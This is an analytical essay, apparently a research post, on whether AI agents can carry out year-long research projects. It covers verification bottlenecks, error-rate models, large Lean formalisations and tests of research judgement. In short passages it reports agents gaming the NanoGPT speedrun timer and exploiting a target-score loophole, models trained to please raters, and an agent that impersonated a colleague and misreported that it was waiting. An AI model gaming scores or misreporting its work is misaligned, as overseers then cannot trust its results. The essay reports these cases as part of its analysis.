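If thinking gets faster and testing doesn't, untested ideas pile up. Suppose a laboratory can test two hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number its researchers think of from two a month to ten. After a year, they have tested 24 and 96 are waiting. The extra ideas are useful only if someone can tell which 24 of the 120 are the most promising. If the choice is no better than chance, the laboratory learns no more than it did before.

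Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* argues that faster production could make matters worse. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while scientific progress, by the measures the essay considers, stayed constant or slowed. On this view, AI speeds up a part of research that isn't causing the delay.

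A *Nature* study of 41 million papers, described in Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, provides some evidence of this. Scientists who used AI tools published three times as many papers, but the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5%. This looks like a parallelisation penalty across science, with more people working on the same things. AI may not have caused all of the difference in output, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The study also covers mostly older and simpler AI than the agents of 2026.

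### When speed can replace ability

A fast researcher who often fails can still solve a problem sooner than a slow one who usually succeeds, provided that failures are quick to recognise. For example, an expert might reliably solve a problem in 100 hours, while a model working 50 times as fast takes two hours per attempt but succeeds only one time in ten. The model would need ten attempts on average, or 20 hours of work.

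If a program can check each answer in a minute, the model needs about 20 hours and finishes well before the expert. If a person has to spend 20 hours on each check, the ten attempts take 220 hours, more than twice as long as the expert needs. The model finishes first only if each check takes less than eight hours.

Real attempts are also less independent than this example assumes. A model that lacks an essential idea may still fail after a thousand attempts, so speed helps most when a model can already do the task some of the time.

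Outside mathematics and software, checking often takes an expert's time. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that academic scientists using ChatGPT asked it to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise. The people best able to check the work also have the least time to spare, so faster models could easily produce more than they can check.

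In December 2025, the physicist Matthew Schwartz found that Anthropic's Claude worked like a strong graduate student at 20 times the speed, but he had to pull it back from dead ends, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. In summer 2026, he instead looked for problems that suited the model, and built BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. It computed 30 difficult integrals from particle physics, including 15 that nobody had calculated before. In three months, the project produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields.

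No physicist could write 36 manuscripts in three months, so speed clearly made a difference here. But *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that many of the connections to other fields were at first technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, and specialists had to steer the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. An ecologist warned that one finding would probably interest nobody, then helped turn it into a better model. Schwartz also noticed that he could judge Claude's claims in his own field but tended to agree with its claims in other fields.

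Speed is least useful when nobody catches a mistake until the end. Suppose a model working on the project with 50 dependent steps makes a serious mistake in one step out of 20. If nobody notices, the chance that all 50 steps are sound is 0.95^50, or about 8%. A model that works 50 times as fast will finish in a week, but its answer will very likely be wrong. If a quick test after each step catches nine mistakes out of ten and the model repairs them, the chance rises to 78%, and the repairs add only a few hours. Speed then helps because the model can redo faulty work as soon as a test catches it.

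## Whether a year-long project is more than a chain of short tasks

An expert's year of research consists of many smaller jobs, such as reading papers, writing programs and checking results, and models can already do a lot of them. If every year-long project could be split into separate week-long pieces, models that can do a week's work could take on such projects now. But if some pieces depend on an understanding that takes months to build, running more copies of those models won't help.

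Ngo's view falls between the two. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he argues that projects longer than a year almost always split into parts that don't need the full context. He doesn't say this about shorter projects. If it were true of them, his scale would be pointless, because a system that could do every one-hour task could do everything.

Steven Byrnes argued in the comments that months of work on something new give people concepts they couldn't get from any shorter task. He imagined giving a good tinkerer a machine unlike anything on the internet. Over several weeks, the tinkerer takes it apart, adjusts and swaps its parts, and watches what changes. By the end, the tinkerer can think for a second and suggest improvements that Byrnes believed no language model could find. Byrnes learned the same way when he spent a month or two on a new kind of lidar. When someone proposed a laser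 with lower peak power, he could immediately list the good and bad effects on performance, then start on ways to deal with the bad ones.

Suppose 40 engineers had each spent one day on the lidar instead. One could have studied the laser and another the detector, but Byrnes mostly learned how choices about such parts affect one another. The last engineer would have had 39 sets of notes to read and might have needed weeks to turn them into the same understanding.

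Byrnes thought that language models would need new algorithms to do research like this. Recent results in mathematics are evidence against this view. OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem in autumn 2026, and Anthropic describes AI work on the Riemann hypothesis as novel mathematics. But the strange machine would be a harder test, because mathematicians write down much of what they know and a model can test a mathematical idea without a physical experiment.

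### How errors accumulate

Even when a project does split, one bad part can ruin the whole. The philosopher Toby Ord turned this into a simple model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

success = 0.5^(t / h)

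Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. The 80% horizon is

h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 h

so a 50% horizon of a 40-hour week implies an 80% horizon of 13 hours, about a third of a week.

A constant failure rate fitted METR's first results roughly as well as METR's own curve did. Ord took this as a sign that long tasks are chains of steps in which failing any one step means failing the task, and that the agents of the time recovered badly from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They finished about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would mean finishing 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they finished more than 20%.

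Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on:

success = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hours is less likely to fail in the next one. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. This result persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant rate, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

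The next table applies each assumption to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. METR's curve uses the same slope as the worked example for its formula.

| Assumption | 80% horizon | Success on four weeks' work | Success on a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 13 hours | 6% | less than one in a trillion |
| Falling rate, k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 20% | 0.07% |
| Falling rate, k = 0.37, as for people | 2 hours | 31% | 5% |
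| METR's curve | 8 hours | 23% | 3% |

Hamilton's curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for another seven, so the data hardly favour either. But for a task that takes a work-year, METR's curve gives a success rate about 45 times as high as the falling-rate curve with k = 0.6 does.

Measured horizons already include the effect of accumulating errors, so those errors are not a separate reason to push back the seven-year forecast. The shape of the curve does affect how long people must wait for reliability. If the error rate is constant, an 80% chance of finishing a work-year takes 1.6 more doublings of the horizon than a 50% chance. If k is 0.6, it takes 2.7 more. At the latest pace, the additional 1.1 doublings would take about four months.

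Hamilton also found that k has barely changed as models have improved. Better models fail less often at every point in a task, but they don't seem to have become more like people, who rarely fail once they have a task under control. He warns that there is little data on long tasks, and that length can't be separated from difficulty in METR's data.

### Whether agents really become safer as they go

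That last problem is serious because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each hour on half of all tasks and a 20% chance on the other half. In the first hour, the average failure rate is 10.5%. After ten hours, the agent has failed at most of the hard tasks, so the average rate on the remaining tasks is only about 3%, even though the hourly risk on each task has stayed the same.

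*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that a horizon curve can't rule out a failure rate that rises during every task, however precisely METR measures the curve.

Comparing two runs of a ten-hour task with one run of a comparable 20-hour task shows whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, completing the ten-hour task twice in a row is as hard as completing the 20-hour task once. If the rate falls, the 20-hour task is easier, because the model is less likely to fail in the second ten hours than if it started again. If the rate rises, the 20-hour task is harder.

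No model in METR's data showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. The comparison pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models in the older set of results and nine of ten in the newer set. When the analysis included only tasks on which METR had timed people, it pointed to a rising rate for none of the leading models in the newer set. The method also assumes that a 20-hour task is like a ten-hour task that keeps going. If longer tasks are harder per hour, the failure rate can appear to rise when it doesn't. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* therefore proposes giving agents the same task at several lengths and planting mistakes to see whether they recover.

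Agents often recover badly when a run fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The typical mistake came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence of the mistake before the end, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. No response undid a mistake, but this is partly because the sample contains only failures. If the agents had repaired the damage, the run would probably have succeeded and so not been included. The systems are also older than the best agents of late 2026.

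### Software projects worth months of work

Errors matter much less when something catches them early. By March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt had seen models complete software projects that would take people months or years. They did best on tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. For such tasks, he tentatively put the 50% horizon of public models between a month and several years. That is about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be only four times as long.

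Greenblatt gave AI agents two large projects, with instructions that took him an hour or two to write. The agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. One program matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The other was mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code was poor in both, and he had to remind the agents to keep going and to tidy up.

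Greenblatt's explanation is that a model can write tests and then keep improving its program until they pass. A mistake shows up as a failed test and wastes only a little time. He thinks an agent good enough at noticing and fixing its mistakes could work on such a task indefinitely, in which case each doubling of the horizon would be easier than the last. He expected the horizon for these tasks to reach years or decades at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, but only hours or days at 90%.

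The same approach worked much less well on AI research. When the agents had to improve something people had already optimised, they made as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to just over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were poor at finding ideas and choosing between them.

### A measure that lets people split the work too

A commenter replied that Greenblatt's figure, given in months, might be the wrong one to use. METR's measure compares a model with one person doing the whole job, but these agents were working more like a huge team of newcomers. The commenter proposed a different question: if an unlimited number of people could each work on the project for only T hours, how large would T have to be for them to finish?

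For a copy of an existing program, T may be small. A newcomer can pick one failing test, see how the original program behaves, write the missing piece and hand the project over. The tests show whether the new piece has broken anything else. The commenter thought that people with a few days each could finish projects like Greenblatt's, which would put the horizon at a few days or a week. Such a team would also write messy code and make many mistakes in whatever the tests don't cover, and the agents' programs had the same faults.

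Greenblatt thought this reading was reasonably likely, but said there should be a limit on total labour, perhaps 100 times what the project normally needs. For a work-year, that would still allow 5,000 people to spend a week each. He also pointed out that a one-week horizon matters much more on this measure than on METR's, because a model that could do anything people can do in week-long shifts might speed up AI research a great deal.

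The seven-year forecast counts results however a system gets them, so it doesn't matter whether a model needs to split the work. But Greenblatt's results are little evidence of how models would do on projects that a crowd of newcomers couldn't finish. The commenter expected models to do worse on those, and nobody knows what share of research such projects make up.

### Two very large proofs

Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a programming language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic, they proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote about six billion tokens. At 60 million tokens per work-year, that is 100 years of human thought, or about seven hours per theorem, including planning and failed attempts. By this rough count, the agents completed a century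 of work as tens of thousands of one-day tasks.

People directed very little of the work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that people wrote a one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics. They occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. The agents decided which statements they needed, and usually had another agent check that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false statements. On the fifth morning, the agents' shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of Mazur's theorem, but they finished the proof that evening.

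Organising the work mattered as much as doing it. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps every statement in one tree and records which statements depend on which. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, people and agents can work on different parts of the tree at once.

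Anthropic later repeated the project with 1,000 agents and almost no human help. They took 28.7 hours and did not use Prove2Me, according to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). One agent led the rest and set up a shared database in its first ten minutes. An agent had put the chance of proving the hardest part below 1%, but about 750 agents proved it by breaking it into 2,418 subtasks, some of them ten levels down. Anthropic had supplied the main outline of the split by giving the agents 59 intermediate results to aim for, along with 47 lemmas from the earlier work.

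In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. For the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work, Axiom's staff set a loose hierarchy and the agents found tasks they could do in parallel, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

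Mathematicians had already divided the work of classifying the finite simple groups among themselves. Scientific American puts the proof at some 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2024), a forum member suggested that AI might soon formalize the proof because its arguments need less machinery than those for Fermat's Last Theorem, although its length made the task hopeless for people.

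Both projects were easy to split up because an agent can use a theorem without knowing how it was proved. The theorem's exact statement is all the next agent needs, and Lean can immediately check whether a proof is valid. Byrnes had no comparable statement of his understanding of the lidar to give a colleague.

Finding the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also different from formalising it. After a reviewer found a gap in 1993, Andrew Wiles spent a year trying to close it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had discarded would work. A newcomer with only a week might not have known about that approach, or might have had no reason to return to it. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's success, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to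 prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Working in isolation also made the result clumsy. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and more than 300 files contain the same basic lemma. When Anthropic moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the files needed individual repairs. Anyone who wanted to build on this proof would have a lot of tidying to do. Buzzard's project is slower partly because its contributors are writing general results that other mathematicians can read and reuse.

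Splitting has nevertheless spread to work that once seemed unsuitable. In June 2025, Anthropic thought that teams of agents were a poor fit for tasks whose steps all depend on each other, as they often do in programming, according to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that by November 2026, more than 1,000 agents had built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days, with drivers, storage, windows and an installer. People have built many operating systems, though, so it was already roughly clear what the parts should be.

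### Memory and learning during a project

A single copy of a model also has to split up a long project, because it can't hold the whole project in its context. GPT-6 Astra can hold only about 35 hours of human thought at a time. After that, it has to continue from notes or a summary, much as if a new person took over the project every week.

Byrnes doubted that notes could be enough. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, while notes only change the text it reads. He pointed out that no text, however long, would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3. If a year of research changes a person in a way that is more like training than like taking notes, an agent with fixed weights would keep losing the most valuable part of what it learned.

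The comparison may overstate how much notes need to convey. GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 at almost everything, while a researcher learns much less than that from a year on one project. Greenblatt thinks models are already far better than people at quickly understanding a complicated situation if it is clearly written down. The Fermat project supports his view. Its agents failed when they lost track of each other's work, and succeeded once they had a shared record of what to prove next.

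But that record consisted of exact statements, which are unusually easy to write down. A researcher who learns that a certain kind of experiment tends to mislead may struggle to explain the lesson so that a newcomer would apply it at the right moment. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, says that a Lean expert at first taught the company's agents a sense of taste, and that over time the agents picked it up on their own. Axiom also trains its own models, so this doesn't show that notes alone would have been enough.

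If notes aren't enough, developers could keep training a model during the project. That would answer Byrnes's objection more directly, but a project may produce few clear successes to train on, and in some fields each result takes weeks.

### Testing whether longer thought solves harder problems

In an exchange with Kokotajlo, a commenter called Thane proposed a test of whether models can sustain original research. A model would have to solve ever harder research problems as it gets more time to think in sequence. The extra sequential thinking would have to help much more than running extra copies in parallel, and human help would have to stay constant or grow very slowly.

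The comparison with parallel copies is meant to rule out guessing. OpenAI's o3 may have raised its scores on some tests by producing thousands of answers and choosing the most common one, which takes a lot of computing but doesn't require any single line of thought to get longer or better.

Kokotajlo asked whether it would count if a model could solve only easy olympiad math problems with a million tokens of thought, but much harder research-level problems with a billion. Thane said no, because the model might be generating possible proofs and checking each one until something worked, which thousands of copies could do equally well. Thane would accept the mathematics example only if the model's reasoning showed that it was approaching the problem strategically.

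Kokotajlo also suggested a more practical test, in which a model receives his notes on a safety research programme, carries out the programme and reports the results, with one 20-minute conversation a day. Over 250 working days, that would be 83 hours of human help, or 4% of a work-year. Thane thought passing the test would show that AI can speed up research, but that a model might pass by relying on patterns of work it had learned in training. Those patterns might not be enough for a longer or stranger project.

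The Fermat runs meet the condition about human help but not the one about sequential thought. The second run was nine times as fast as the first, with a newer model, a head start and far more agents working at once. The evidence on longer thought is weaker because, although extra time seldom helped the agents in *AgentTime*, many of their tasks left little room for improvement.

A fairer trial would give one copy an open research problem and compare its results after a million tokens with its results after a billion. Generating a billion tokens takes six months at 62 tokens a second, but only 15 days at the 750 tokens a second of OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, so researchers could now run this trial on problems that don't require slow experiments.

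## Whether skill at checkable work carries over to all research

Someone has to judge the results of such a trial in order to compare them. A computer can check a formal proof or test a program in seconds, but it can't determine whether a question was worth asking or whether a new theory explains anything. The seven-year forecast covers every research task, so it depends on how well models perform on work that no program can grade.

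### Why training favours checkable work

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt a model makes at a task. A program that takes ten seconds to score an attempt can score 10,000 of them in about 28 hours on one machine. An expert who takes ten minutes per attempt would need about 1,700 hours, or most of a work-year, to score the same number. If each attempt is a year-long biology project, the first scores come after a year.

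The scores also have to be accurate, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score. If a rater gives confident writing too much credit, the model learns to write confidently.

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes large gains from this kind of training, especially where answers are easy to verify. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to 25% in less than a year. Developers can't easily use the same training for some other work, such as choosing a new research direction (Newsroom America).

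Many projects need both kinds of skill. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the study of voting. A proof can settle the mathematical question of whether a set of rules for a voting system contradicts itself. Whether the rules capture what people mean by a fair election is what the paper calls a conceptual question, which has no known answer and no agreed method for finding one, although good arguments still help. A social scientist designing a voting system has to deal with both questions.

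### METR's tests of judgement

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. METR nevertheless rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can be competent without METR wanting to run it.

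This task resembles choosing a research question, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and whether the measurement would mean anything. The result would be easier to interpret if the same staff also judged human proposals, because they might find few of those useful too.

In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR probably used the same task, or a similar one, in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release. The five tasks in that test included a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun and the set of arguments that Cooper and colleagues had built (METR, 2026).

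Each item in that set is a short text defending a position, together with a critique of it. An expert rates the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, such as how central the point it attacks is to the position and how well the attack succeeds. The set contains 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, and five other people rated smaller numbers. For short texts, a rating took 5 to 15 minutes.

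A model rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how far its ratings are from the expert's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses a version with 763 critiques, gives the formula:

loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

Δ is the difference between the model's rating and the expert's. "Dead weight" is the share of the critique that is irrelevant to criticising the position, and "single issue" is how closely the critique sticks to one point. If the expert finds a critique too unclear, only the overall and clarity ratings count.

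One position in the set is that an "ought" can be derived from facts alone. Its argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The "ought" comes in with the second premise, since anyone who calls all her beliefs true also endorses her moral ones. The critique that locates it in the first premise is mistaken, because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes.

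Three experts gave this critique an overall rating between 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. Measured against Cooper's ratings, its loss was 0.73, where 0 is perfect agreement. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much. GPT-5, the best model they tested, had an average loss of 0.21.

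They also measured how often a model puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, counting bad mistakes more heavily. The table shows the results for OpenAI's models, and its last column compares each model's error with that of random ratings, which was 0.173.

| Model | Date of version | Ranking error | Reduction from random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 0.158 | 9% |
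| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 | 16% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.122 | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.127 | 27% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.094 | 46% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 | 54% |

Judgement of this kind improved quickly, even though no program can mark it. It is less clear whether practice on checkable work caused the improvement. When Cooper and colleagues let the same model reason at length before answering, the error hardly changed, falling from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 and rising from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. Their best guess is that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

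The table gives some reason to doubt this. The versions of o3 and GPT-4.1 date from the same week, but OpenAI trained only o3 to reason at length, and o3's error was about a quarter lower than GPT-4.1's. Practice on mathematics and code may have made o3 a better judge in general, even if longer reasoning adds little on a particular question. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model that doesn't reason at length, scored 0.103 and beat o1, so the gap between o3 and GPT-4.1 may reflect other differences between them.

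The ratings are partly subjective, and nearly all the scores measure agreement with one person. Long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the researchers' style. But the researchers chose many critiques because the best models disagreed about them, which makes models look worse. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

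### What a research budget buys

A model could do badly at research because the work is hard to check or because the model has few good ideas. The NanoGPT speedrun helps separate these explanations, since every entry is scored by its training time. If the lack of a clear score were the only obstacle, agents should do very well at the speedrun.

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people and an agent produce the same speedup. To find it, METR (2026) plotted the speedup from each against the money spent. People need 16 hours for each one-percent speedup, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent's gains come fast at first and then level off, so people overtake it when the budget is large enough.

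Claude Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300, which buys a speedup of about 1.3% either way. GPT-5.5's was $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured again, so their horizon was zero.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a one-percent speedup costs $1,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also gave each agent constant access to 32 H100 chips, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. A more economical setup would have achieved the same gains for less money, but METR doubts that the gains would have been much larger.

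At METR's wage, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, while a work-year costs $300,000. The horizon would have to grow about 90-fold, or six and a half doublings, to match a year of expert work on this problem. METR estimates that all 82 records since May 2024 took people about 1,650 hours, so the entire contest took less than a work-year. This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the earlier research that many contributors borrowed from.

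METR asked the contest's maintainer to review the ideas of the two best models. The maintainer would accept about 70% of them, but those ideas accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite came from GPT-5.5, which studied how long each training step took and then rewrote the code that loads the data. One rejected idea was to end the training run at the first check that reached the target score, which works only because the rules happen to set that exact target.

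The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings. People have found more widely useful ideas, such as Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun that many developers now use. One leading contributor told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not computing power.

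A quick, exact score did not give these agents good ideas, and it encouraged some of them to look for loopholes. However, METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The Decoder notes that the next generation did much better on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions or a stated goal. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. Working out a game's goal is closer to research than adjusting settings is, though a game gives much faster feedback than research does.

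A model's skill at finding ideas may improve at a different rate from its skill at judging them. METR also tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem, according to a web summary titled *METR*. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, which would take an experienced engineer several days to a week to think of, test and implement. Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. But Mythos Preview judged ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

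### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Recent results in mathematics are evidence that models can do more than adjust settings. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that by early October, agents running the same model had solved at least 372 long-standing problems, from algebra and geometry to probability and logic. Many had stumped experts for decades. The models can't have memorized the answers, because nobody had solved these problems before.

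The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October contain proofs as well as disproofs, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). AI's success in mathematics therefore can't be explained only by its ability to find counterexamples, which sometimes takes more searching than insight.

Even a counterexample can contain a new idea. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart that had been open since 1946. A week later, people adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports. In October, OpenAI published an advance related to the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said the advance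 would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A proof of the hypothesis itself, found with AI, followed in November.

These results also required a kind of judgement, because a model looking for a proof has to decide which approaches look promising. No program can grade that decision, but training can reward the finished proof, and the models apparently learned to choose approaches along the way. The 372 solutions each took, on average, computing equal to about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models, according to Hindustan Times. That is far too little to find a hard proof by trying everything.

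For the forecast, this is the best evidence that practice on checkable work can teach judgement. But results in other research are rarely as easy to check as a proof, and it may take months to discover that an approach was a bad choice.

People also chose the problems. They drew up the list of Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI posed 4,000 problems to its agents, which solved about 9%. OpenAI didn't say which ones they failed to solve. Even stating a problem properly can take expert work. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom built a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Erdős had stated some of them unclearly, so Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. An AI model that solves one of these problems doesn't have to work that out itself.

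In September 2026, 28 winners of the Fields Medal warned in an open letter that using open problems as tests for AI could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. Jordana Cepelewicz, mathematics editor at *Quanta*, argues in remarks quoted by The Week that people who struggle with a problem take detours and come across questions nobody had thought to ask, while AI models "just skip to the end".

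The unit distance result is a clear counterexample to the worry about techniques. The critics have a better case about questions, because solving a list of set problems doesn't test whether a model can write a good list. According to The Week, some mathematicians have stopped ending their papers with open conjectures because they don't want bots to collect them. That may soon give models more chances to try writing their own lists.

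### Judgement in biology and security

Outside mathematics, the amount of work that models can do has been growing faster than its quality. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes a trial from Anthropic's November 2026 safety report. In the trial, 32 participants used Claude Mythos 5.2 to plan research in a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of these, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released two months earlier.

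But no report from this or any earlier round has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2, like its predecessors, made subtle but frequent errors of judgement. It cited papers only loosely relevant to the work and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. A supervisor would expect such errors from a new doctoral student, and they persisted while the amount of work the model saved nearly doubled.

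The trial was small, and the graders had to guess how long the work would have taken without the model. It also measured plans instead of experiments, but a biologist can lose months to a plan before finding out that it won't work.

Software security is easier to check, but a similar gap appears there. In August, METR (2026) examined how much AI had sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities. Reports of new vulnerabilities had risen sharply, but reports in the more serious categories had generally accelerated less, and databases of flaws that attackers had exploited had grown much more slowly. The slower growth in exploited flaws partly reflects how attackers choose their targets, but it also suggests that counting discoveries overstates how much useful work AI has added. METR also found it hard to measure the value of AI's work in mathematics, though AI had clearly added a lot of it.

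### Whether judgement will catch up

Those who expect judgement to catch up can argue that developers have barely tried to train it. The 1,458 ratings that Cooper and colleagues collected represent about 240 hours of work, at ten minutes each. A hundred times as many would take 12 work-years, which a large AI company could easily pay for. A model trained on those ratings could score other models' attempts, so training would no longer require an expert to rate each one.

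This works for judgements that an expert can make in ten minutes. Whether a year-long project was a good choice often becomes clear only at the end, so collecting 1,458 examples would take 1,458 years of work. A developer could get some examples from past research by showing a model what researchers in a field knew in 2010 and asking which directions would succeed. But the model may already have read how those directions turned out, and journals publish far more successes than failures. The NanoGPT contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and few of those ideas would appear in the contest's records for a model to train on.

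Training on human ratings could also teach a model to impress the raters. Cooper and colleagues point out that a more capable model can have worse judgement if its developer has trained it harder to please users. Agents in the speedrun found ways to exploit the timer, and a tired expert who has ten minutes for each rating would be easier to fool.

The more hopeful possibility is that judgement improves along with other abilities. GPT-5 made half as many ranking errors as GPT-3.5, although as far as is known, nobody set out to teach it philosophy. METR's ratings of evaluation designs improved markedly in a year. If judgement comes mostly from broad knowledge and careful reasoning, improving it may not require new training methods.

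The biology trial is the best evidence that skill at checkable work does not carry over to all research, because the same errors persisted from one model to the next. But a model only has to match experts, who also disagree about which ideas are worth a year of work.

The forecast also allows time for judgement to develop later than software skill. At METR's latest pace, models would be able to do software tasks that take a work-year by mid-2028, more than five years before the end of 2033. At the original pace, the gap is a little under four years. In one year, models' ability to design evaluations went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it. But designing an evaluation is a much smaller job than choosing and steering a year of research, and in a field where it takes a year to find out whether each choice was right, five years allow only about five rounds of practice.

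## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies use their models to help build better ones. If better models then give more help, progress speeds up, and forecasts based on past trends give dates that are too late. The mathematician Irving J. Good wrote in 1966 that an intelligent enough machine could design even better machines. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites Good in explaining how this process, called recursive self-improvement, could lead to an "intelligence explosion".

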